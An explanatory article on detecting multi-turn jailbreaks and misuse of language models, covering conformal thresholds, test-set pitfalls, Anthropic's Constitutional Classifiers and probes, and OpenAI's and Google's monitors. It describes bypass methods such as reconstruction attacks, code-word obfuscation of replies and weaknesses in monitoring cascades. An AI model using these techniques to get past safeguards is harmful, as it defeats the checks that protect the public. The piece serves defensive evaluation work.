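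The provider first collects some attacks and marks the first reply in each that the user should not see. It then chooses the highest threshold that would have stopped enough of these attacks in time. For n attacks and a target rate of γ, "enough" means at least γ × (n + 1). If the provider has 99 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 95 of them. The guarantee is then:

P(the detector stops a new attack before the user sees a harmful reply) ≥ γ

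This follows from ranking the 99 old attacks and the new one from easiest to hardest to stop. If the new attack comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to land at any of the 100 positions. The threshold stops an attack at any of the easiest 95 positions, so the chance of stopping the new attack is at least 95%.

The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order of the attacks carries no information, so nothing distinguishes the new attack in kind from the old ones. Independent draws from a single pool of attackers would satisfy it.

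An attacker who changes tactics during a conversation in response to the model's replies doesn't necessarily break the assumption, because it concerns whole conversations, and the attackers in the provider's collection could also adapt in this way. But the attacker a provider has most reason to worry about studies the deployed detector and invents an attack to get past it. This does break the assumption, because the collection contains nothing like that attack.

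Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new attack techniques limit their method. When they set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to only one conversation at a time. An attacker with an independent 5% chance of success in each conversation has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 conversations. The guarantee also doesn't limit false refusals. A detector that stops every conversation at the start satisfies it, and with fewer than 19 attacks to learn from, stopping every conversation is the only way to guarantee a 95% chance of stopping an attack.

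The number of harmless conversations the detector stops therefore depends on the quality of its scores. Zhang and colleagues improved the scores by combining an existing classifier with a measure of how unusual a turn is. They convert the turn into an embedding and measure its average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones. This measure uses only one turn, as do most of the classifiers they used, so Conf-Guard follows the conversation mainly by checking it at every turn. Adding the history made Llama Guard 3 worse at detecting attacks written by Gemini. With the threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, 73% of those attacks succeeded when the classifier was given the history and 48% when it wasn't.

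### Results that shrink in a different test

Sheta and colleagues showed how much a detector's test results can depend on the harmless conversations in the test. Their detector adds the word "Sure" after the user's messages, as if the model were about to comply. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares the conversation's gradient with an average from known unsafe requests.

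AUROC is the chance that the detector scores an attack above a harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reading three messages at a time, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 when separating 537 attacks written by people from 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini. It reached only 0.76 when separating the same attacks from 2,000 harmless ones in real chat logs.

The threshold carried over even less well. The one that worked best on the machine-written conversations flagged 9% of them but 91% of the real ones, so a company that relied on the first test would have launched a service that refused nearly all its users.

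The machine-written conversations were polished chats about topics such as cooking and travel, and most were only two turns long. Real users get upset, ask about sensitive subjects and role-play. Sheta and colleagues tried three ways of correcting for this difference, including subtracting the part of the signal that harmless conversation produces, but none performed better than the original detector.

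Conversation length can mislead in a similar way. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treated each conversation as a path, with every message as a point positioned by its meaning. Simple classifiers trained on measurements such as how far and how directly the path travelled reached an AUROC of 0.99, but that score may reflect the length of the conversations rather than the shape of their paths.

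Nearly all of the signal came from the number of turns. The automated attacker stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and otherwise continued to the limit of eight. A classifier could therefore do very well by counting turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The remaining signal appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 after two turns, but precision over the six turns was only about 30%.

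Their task also differed from a provider's. All 7,525 conversations were attacks, and the classifiers had to separate the successful ones from the failed ones, so the study can't show whether the shape of a conversation distinguishes an attacker from a legitimate user such as a nurse. The concern about length also applies to other tests, including DeepContext's, where the attacks were longer than the harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues partly addressed it by including 278 long harmless conversations.

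### Why the F1 scores can't be ranked

The two detectors' F1 scores, 0.94 and 0.84, can't be compared directly because F1 depends on precision, which depends on how common attacks are in the test set. Attacks make up 42% of the conversations in the test by Hu and colleagues and 21% in the one by Albrethsen and colleagues. If DeepContext kept the same recall and false positive rate on a test set with 42% attacks, its F1 would rise from 0.84 to about 0.88.

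On real traffic, however, the F1 score would be lower, since presumably far fewer than 42% of conversations are attacks. If 1% were, the detector's F1 would fall from 0.94 to about 0.39, and three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, which matters when a provider sets its threshold.

The test sets also differ in difficulty. The open classifier Qwen3Guard caught 36% of the attacks in the test by Albrethsen and colleagues. In the test by Shen and colleagues, it stopped 21% by the marked turn. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations, and it then blocked 90% of one set of attacks and 44% of another. Although the studies used different thresholds, results ranging from 21% to 90% are too varied to summarize with a single recall figure.

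The definition of F1 can also vary. TurnGate's published F1 of 0.70 combines the share of harmless conversations it lets through with a score that gives partial credit for blocking an attack too early, instead of taking the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluations report what the monitor could observe and the earliest point at which the harmful aim could be identified. Reporting both would at least show when two detectors had been given different tasks.

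Ranking detectors fairly requires running them on the same conversations, with thresholds set to produce the same false positive rate. Several of these studies run competing detectors on their own test sets, but a developer who chooses the test conversations and trains on similar ones still has an advantage.

Language models wrote many of those conversations. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of the 5,856 attacks (55%) in their test set. Another 802 come from a collection that Albrethsen and colleagues class as automated. About half of the harmless conversations are also machine-written.

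Machine-written test conversations may make a detector look more accurate than it is, because a program that follows one set of instructions tends to repeat itself. If the training data come from similar programs, the detector can learn those repeated patterns, and removing duplicates from the test set won't prevent that. Ma and colleagues found that their system caught nearly all attacks within three turns, and concluded that current automated attacks escalate in fairly predictable ways.

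Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. At a 5% false refusal rate, and with target models instructed to comply, Conf-Guard's best version missed 3% of attacks written by GPT-4.1, 12.5% of those written by Gemini, and 47% of those written by people. The harmless conversations in the last test were probably also harder to classify, because they came from real chat logs. GPT-4.1, used as a classifier, flagged 13.5% of them but none of the harmless conversations in the other two tests.

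The gradient detector failed against an automated attacker, so machine-written attacks aren't always easier to catch. A provider's tests therefore need both human-written and machine-written attacks, along with harmless conversations from its own users.

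## Detectors that judge the reply together with the request

Most detectors that score whole conversations come from research papers, but Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have run on a live service, and the company has published test results for several versions. The first version checked the request and the reply separately. Attackers exploited this separation, so later versions judge the reply in light of the request.

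### Two separate checks

Anthropic calls its written list of allowed and forbidden content a "constitution". On chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

In 2025, Anthropic described a system with two classifiers. An input classifier read the request before the model answered, and an output classifier read only the reply. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the service cut the reply off if the estimate passed a threshold.

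With this pair in place, only 4.4% of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts in the 2025 test succeeded. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. This rise wasn't statistically significant, so the figure is only rough. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

People had attacked an earlier prototype by hand. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards for most forbidden questions in a domain. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but no single strategy got detailed answers to all ten target questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which makes this result less impressive.

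Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Several of the successful methods disguised the wording of the request or the reply.

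### What separate checks miss

In later testing, Anthropic found two general ways to get past the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into fragments, scatters them through harmless material such as a long piece of code, and asks the model to put them back together. The input classifier may detect nothing forbidden in any single part of the prompt.

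In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. For example, attackers had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the reply looked like advice about food. The output classifier could not decode the terms because they were explained in the request, which it did not see. Some disguises, such as standard computer encodings, are easier to deal with because a classifier can recognize them from the reply alone.

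An attacker can combine the two methods, hiding the question from one classifier and the answer from the other. The attack could then succeed even if each classifier's decision is reasonable for the text it checks.

Disguises also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 under two of these attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. This offers some protection, because an attacker who needs reliable instructions would get worse ones. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

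### One classifier for both sides

In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor called Constitutional Classifiers++. It starts with the exchange classifier, which reads the request first and can block it before the model answers. If the classifier lets the request through, it reads the reply as the model writes it, judging each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. The service stores the calculations for the earlier text so the classifier doesn't have to repeat them for every batch.

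Judging the reply together with the request makes code words much less useful. If the request sets up a private meaning for "flavoring", the classifier can use that meaning when the word appears in the reply. Seeing both also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the fragments at the start of its reply, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

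To judge the reply together with the request, Anthropic ran its input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on the reply as well instead of training a special model. In tests by human attackers, this system had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query as the earlier pair of classifiers.

It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from reading both sides, because the old output classifier was also a smaller model than Haiku, and Anthropic's 2025 experiments had shown that larger classifiers catch more attacks. Testing a Haiku classifier that read only the replies would have helped separate the two effects. Apart from this experiment, there is still a reason to read both sides, since even a very large classifier can't reliably decode a private code word without the message that defined it.

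The larger classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. The rest of Anthropic's work on the system mainly aimed to reduce this without letting more attacks through.

### Checking most traffic cheaply

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so a provider can save money by giving them only a quick check. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes the suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The average cost is:

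cost per exchange = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

Anthropic's first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as its second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average total is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure.

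By this formula, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. Anthropic reports that the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The difference between 2.3 and 1.8 may come from rounding, or suspicious exchanges may be longer than average.

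The cascade also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a flag at the first stage normally leads only to a second check, which the user may never notice. If the first stage could refuse requests, flagging 10% of traffic would make the service unbearable. With the second check in place, the provider can set a low threshold and use a fairly crude first classifier. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor, for instance, the first stage checks only the topic.

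The first stage needs a low threshold because the second stage can't catch attacks that the first one misses. If the first stage flags 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 86% of all attacks. Anthropic set its first threshold so that the vast majority of attacks in its own tests would reach the second stage.

Escalating fewer exchanges wouldn't have reduced compute much further, because the first stage alone accounted for 0.33. To reduce it substantially, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

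### Reading the model's internal states

The main model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the conversation. It passes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so the activations for a word in the reply can carry information about the request. Normally the model uses these numbers only to produce its next token.

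An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with virtually no extra computation. Anthropic's 2026 system uses a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For token t:

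z(t) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at that token from all the layers, joined into one long list. Training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. The result, z, is called a logit, and this formula turns it into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 3 means about 95%, and a logit of −3 means about 5%.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. About 1.4% of the attacks in Anthropic's test succeeded when the probe used all the layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer.

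### Averaging away a spike

A reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and the probe gives each one a score. If one score above the threshold were enough to stop the reply, a single odd token could ruin a harmless answer. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

average at t = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 20. That one token alone would have a probability of harm of almost 100%. But the average logit is (20 − 45) / 16, or −1.56, which corresponds to about 17%. If three of the sixteen tokens had a logit of 20, the average would be 1.31 and the probability about 79%. Averaging can thus keep an isolated spike from producing a high probability, while a short run of spikes still produces one.

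Averaging over 16 tokens worked about the best in Anthropic's tests. Averaging over many more made the probe worse, presumably because the harmless tokens around a short harmful passage then outweigh it in the average.

In use, the system replaces this with a running average, which requires it to remember only one number:

new average = α × latest logit + (1 − α) × old average

The protection against spikes now depends on α. If α is 1/16, a logit of 20 after a long run of −3s again brings the average to −1.56. If α is 1/2, the same spike brings it to 8.5, and the probe's estimated probability that the exchange is harmful is close to 1.

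### A harmless opening with a harmful ending

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the predictions are far from the correct labels. This is difficult because Anthropic labels each exchange as a whole, while the probe has to make a prediction at every token.

Two replies might begin with the same two paragraphs on laboratory safety, after which one describes a school experiment and the other a chemical weapon. If every token gets the label of its exchange, the probe is trained to classify the safety advice as harmless in one example and harmful in the other. Its best prediction for the advice is then a 50% probability of harm. A threshold low enough to catch attacks might therefore block many harmless replies about chemistry.

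Anthropic's answer is to give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Each token gets a share of the total weight:

share of token t = e^(average at t / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

loss = sum over all tokens of (share × error)

The error is −ln(p) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is calculated from the averaged logit. The temperature, τ, controls how unevenly the formula weights the tokens, and Anthropic set it to 1. As τ approaches 0, only the token with the highest score counts, and when τ is very large, all the tokens count equally.

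This invented example has three tokens, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe scores the opening as harmless and the ending as harmful.

| Correct label for the exchange | Loss if all tokens count equally | Loss with Anthropic's weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe works correctly, but equal weighting still gives it a large loss because it scored the opening as harmless. Anthropic's weighting gives the last token 99.8% of the weight, so the opening hardly affects the loss.

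The high score at the end of the harmless exchange is a false alarm. Anthropic's weighting makes the loss about three times as large as equal weighting does. This suits a service that streams its replies, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

A probe that misses the harm altogether still gets a high loss under this weighting. If all three logits were −4 in a harmful exchange, the tokens would get equal weight and the loss would be about 4, so training would raise at least some of the logits.

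The 2025 output classifier had the same problem. Anthropic trained it partly on the highest score so far, because the service can't take back a decision to stop a reply. But then only the highest-scoring token affects the training, which can make it unstable. When Anthropic tried both methods on probes, combining the new weighting with averaging let fewer attacks through than using the highest score. Each new technique also helped on its own, but less than the two together.

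### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work it had not used for training. It set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let fewer attacks through than the cascade's original first stage and nearly matched the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

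The probe and the Haiku classifier together did better than either one alone. They also did better than two separate classifiers together, apparently because the probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges it used to measure the result, which will have made all the combinations look slightly better than they are. For the probe and Haiku, an equal weighting was close to the best, so this probably made little difference.

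Anthropic also argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. That may be true, but these 7,000 exchanges can't show it, because they were recorded from attacks on other systems by people who weren't trying to fool this probe.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange as the model generates the reply. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

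final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final logit is −0.6, or a 35% probability of harm. If the classifier gives 1, the final logit is 2.1, or 89%. Anthropic compares the escalation to passing a case to a manager, although the probe's score still counts for slightly more than half of the final logit.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attacks, but even a rate this low can affect many people on a busy service.

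The probe uses almost no compute, so the average is about 0.055 times the compute of the second stage, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is a nearly eightfold reduction, as Anthropic reports.

| System | Safeguard cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
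| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate fell less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announcement gives an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the small 2025 sample of conversations and a system with a different constitution. The table compares the systems on production traffic and shows a drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The final system also refuses somewhat more than the two versions before it, though it clearly uses less compute.

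### Attacks on the four systems

Anthropic paid people to attack all four systems. It counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if the attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. The attackers sent far more queries to some systems than to others, so rates are more useful than counts.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Rough 95% interval |
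|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The first three number columns use Anthropic's data. The intervals are rough and treat the discoveries as independent rare events that follow a Poisson distribution. Each interval gives the range of true rates that would fit the count reasonably well.

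The intervals for all four systems include every rate from 1.0 to 2.1, so the ranking is much less certain than it looks from the single figures. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate and put it slightly behind the two before it.

Two systems can differ in strength even when their intervals overlap, but a direct comparison of the first and last is also inconclusive. If both had the same true rate, their 14 weaknesses would still split at least this heavily against the first system about 15% of the time.

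The evidence that judging the exchange helps at all is somewhat better. The three systems that do this had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction a little under 5% of the time. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because one skilled attacker may have found several related weaknesses.

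The tests also differed slightly. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave the attackers sample questions with scoring guides. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The guides would have made attacking easier, while the lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. The main models differed too, although Anthropic expects the classifier to matter more than the model it protects.

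The time taken to find a weakness isn't a much better guide. The only weakness found in the final system took 30 hours to find, which Anthropic points out is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a system with 13 discoveries will usually have a shorter minimum than a system with one, because the minimum is taken over more times.

Four attacks on the separate classifiers and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. No attack from the bounty programme did so against the cascade or the final system. However, Anthropic notes that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

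Paid attackers sent 569,000 queries to the cascade without finding a universal jailbreak that experts did find. They sent only about a third as many to the final system, which makes its clean record less reassuring. Anthropic doesn't name the experts, but its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving two government institutes access to its systems at various stages of development to look for weaknesses.

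Some failures occur outside the classifier. During the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a fault in its own software had released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. Classifiers also miss traffic that is never sent to them. Constantin (2026), citing Anthropic's own risk report, reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million contractor exchanges over 11 months.

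### Very long prompts

Anthropic cut the exchanges in its probe experiments to 20,000 tokens. Google and OpenAI have also developed probes, and Google had difficulty with much longer prompts.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes check only the user's input, but combining many token scores poses the same problem. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests embedded in large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

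A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, because the few harmful tokens hardly affected the average. A second linear probe used the highest value of a running average (α = 1/2) and missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts, since a longer text offers more chances for a high score. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though judging by the percentages there were probably only 61 of these.

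The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. But it missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, while the linear probe that flagged so many harmless conversations missed 5%.

These results show that a method of combining scores that works on ordinary chats may not work on a million tokens of code. Anthropic's probe wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way, because Google's linear probes used one layer instead of all of them, were trained differently and covered a different subject.

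Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, uses the probe alone for clear cases. The system passes a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls in between. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The work led Google to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

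### Finding the harmful part of a long task

A probe can learn when to stop a reply from a single label for each exchange. Such labels are less useful when a model carries out a long agentic task with many tool calls and the provider wants to block one step but let the rest continue. For example, if the user asks for something harmful and the model refuses, the probe should flag the request but not the refusal.

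Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI addressed this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They divided agents' work into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. Their probe is recurrent, like DeepContext, but it updates its state after every token instead of every message. They trained it with a version of Anthropic's weighted loss, applied within each chunk.

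They trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one learned from a label for each chunk of a task and the other from a single label for the whole task. In a typical pair, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests and the probe with whole-task labels scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At deciding only whether a task contained any harm, the probe with whole-task labels did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95. Anthropic's labels cover much shorter stretches of text than these tasks, so its probe may lose less precision than this comparison suggests.

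Memory also helped mainly with locating the harmful part of a task. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless tasks, the recurrent probe detected 93% of harmful chunks, while a probe without memory detected 83%. For whole tasks, the figures were 94% and 93%. The extra memory is therefore useful mainly to a provider that wants to intervene at a particular step rather than stop the whole task.

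The recurrent probe still often flagged harm late. Among 2,828 tasks with harmful content, its first flag came during the first chunk labelled harmful in 56% of cases, after it in 28%, and before it in 10%. In the other 6%, it flagged nothing. Some of the early flags may be right, because Alfano and colleagues examined flagged chunks labelled harmless and found that many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

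Their measurements also show that a probe adds more overhead in practice than its arithmetic alone would. They held back each token until the probe had scored it. On four graphics processors serving 64 users, sharing one processor with the probe reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

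## Where the checks run before and during a reply

Alfano and colleagues held back each token until a probe had scored it, which slows every reply a little. A provider can also check the request before the model starts, check the reply without holding it back, or check the finished reply before sending it. A later check covers more text, but by then the user has either waited longer or already received some of the reply.

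### One reply on a timeline

Suppose a user sends a message at 0 seconds (all timings here are invented). The model starts writing at 0.5 seconds and produces 50 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply is complete at 10.5 seconds. The request and the first 200 tokens of the reply look harmless, but at 4.5 seconds the model starts writing something it should withhold. A check needs 25 tokens of that passage to recognize it. The model has written those by 5.0 seconds, and the check takes another 0.6 seconds to reach a verdict, at 5.6 seconds. A check on the request alone takes 0.3 seconds.

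| Where the check runs | What it can read | First words of a harmless reply | Harmful tokens the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The request and earlier turns | 0.8 s | All 300, because the request looks harmless |
| Alongside, with the stream running | The same, plus the reply so far | 0.5 s | 55 |
| Alongside, with a pause on suspicion | The same, plus the reply so far | 0.5 s | 25 |
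| Alongside, with a constant hold of 1.1 s | The same, plus the reply so far | 1.6 s | 0 |
| On the finished reply | The same, plus the whole reply | 11.1 s | 0 |

The check before generation fails here only because the request shows no sign of harm. It would stop an openly harmful request at 0.3 seconds, before the user received anything. The service can hide the delay by starting the model at the same time as the check and holding the model's first words until the check finishes. The model needs 0.5 seconds to produce those words anyway, so the user waits no longer, although the service wastes some computing on requests it refuses. Reasoning models leave even more time for the check because they work through a problem in hidden text before they answer.

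If the reply keeps streaming during the check, the user receives the 25 tokens the check needs and another 30 before it finishes. Together these are about 40 words, enough for a password but not for most laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models released that July, argues that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. OpenAI is therefore less concerned about a single reply getting past one layer of its defences.

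An app can remove text from the screen, but the user may already have copied it. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, a software fault released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which would be about two and a half seconds of text on this timeline.

A service that pauses a reply on suspicion needs two checks. A fast check runs continuously. If it fires 5.0 seconds into the reply, the service stops sending text while a slower check takes 0.6 seconds to reach a verdict. After a false alarm, the user notices a short pause, but if the model kept writing during it, the service sends the held text at once and the reply still finishes on time. If the fast check fires before a harmful passage begins, none of that passage reaches the user.

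Delaying the output by a constant 1.1 seconds leaves time for both the 25 tokens and the verdict, so the user receives none of the harmful passage, but it also delays every harmless reply. A faster check shortens the delay, to about a tenth of a second with the probe that Alfano and colleagues tested. However, they released each token as soon as the probe had scored it, so the start of a harmful passage could still reach the user if the probe needed later tokens to detect the harm.

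A check on the finished reply has the most text to examine and delays the reply's completion by only 0.6 seconds. However, the user sees an empty screen for 11 seconds. That wait would be irritating in a chat but wouldn't matter for a program that drafts emails overnight.

### OpenAI's checks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI runs the same two-stage scan on every conversation with the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to detect help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. A fast topic classifier first checks only whether the content concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a reasoning monitor, a language model trained for this task, decides where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of threats, if anywhere. The monitor blocks replies in the high-risk parts of the list.

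As in other cascades, the first stage can be crude. It would send both a virology lecture and a weapons recipe to the monitor, which applies the policy.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which work on the model's internal states like the probes described earlier. They serve as extra topic classifiers, and a flag from any one classifier sends the case to the monitor. The system can also pause a reply mid-stream when the activations suggest that the model "may be about to generate harmful content". A separate check then runs, and the system blocks the reply if the check confirms the harm or resumes the stream if it doesn't. OpenAI uses the pause for higher-risk cases and then passes worrying conversations to the reasoning monitor.

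The system card doesn't give the length of the pause, which must depend mostly on the separate check. A small classifier might take 50 milliseconds, too short to notice. A reasoning model that writes 200 tokens at 100 tokens a second before its verdict would take two seconds. If the system paused 5% of replies for two seconds, the average wait across all replies would be a tenth of a second. But a virologist might trigger the pause with every question and wait two seconds each time.

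Pauses are probably more awkward in speech, where two seconds of silence can sound like a dropped call. OpenAI designed the checks on its GPT-Live-1 voice models to be on par with those for text, and added others specifically for voice.

The company tested the two-stage system on difficult examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic, and reported its recall:

| | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
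|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the reply, checking both cuts misses from about 10% to 5% in biology, but only from 20.2% to 19.4% in cybersecurity. The prompt check in cybersecurity therefore catches almost nothing that the reply check would miss, but it can still be worth running because it can stop a request before the model writes anything.

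These figures don't include a false positive rate, so they don't show how many harmless requests the system blocks at that recall. OpenAI does report that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and admits that this can hinder harmless users.

### Different checks within one family

Luna has no activation classifiers, probably in part because OpenAI has to train and tune a separate one for each model. An activation classifier works only with the model it was trained on, because the same idea produces different numbers inside a different model. The topic classifier and the reasoning monitor take text as input, so they can work with any model.

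The company says each model's safeguards reflect what that model can do. It rates all three as "High" for both biology and cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous abilities. But when it describes finding vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, it names only Sol and Terra. An attacker might well prefer Luna for its lighter checks, so giving it lighter checks makes sense only if it is much less useful for an attack.

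GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra kept the two-stage scan and the pause from GPT-5.6, and the main addition was a monitor for agents. OpenAI adds in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its monitors now read more context for users it considers high-risk.

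Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rated both High, and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna respectively. GPT-6 Luna, like its predecessor, therefore had no activation classifiers.

The ratings changed with GPT-6.2 in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both Astra and Sol are now rated Critical for cybersecurity. If OpenAI still matches its safeguards to each model's abilities, GPT-6.2 Sol should have protections closer to Astra's than its predecessor did.

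Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release show why a provider needs checks outside the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, asked several versions for help with evading screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with the external biology classifiers switched off rarely refused. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request, so testing only the complete service would have hidden the model's weakness. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

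### Checks that an operator adds

An operator can also check messages before sending them to the provider, replies before showing them to the user, or both. These checks follow the same timeline as the provider's, and their delays add to the provider's own. An operator that waits for the finished reply before checking it can't stream it to the user, even if the provider streams.

An operator can run an open guard model, such as Llama Guard or Granite Guardian, on its own hardware, so the conversation doesn't have to go to another company for checking. A cloud filter, such as Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, requires no hardware, but the operator has to send it the text and can't retrain the model behind it.

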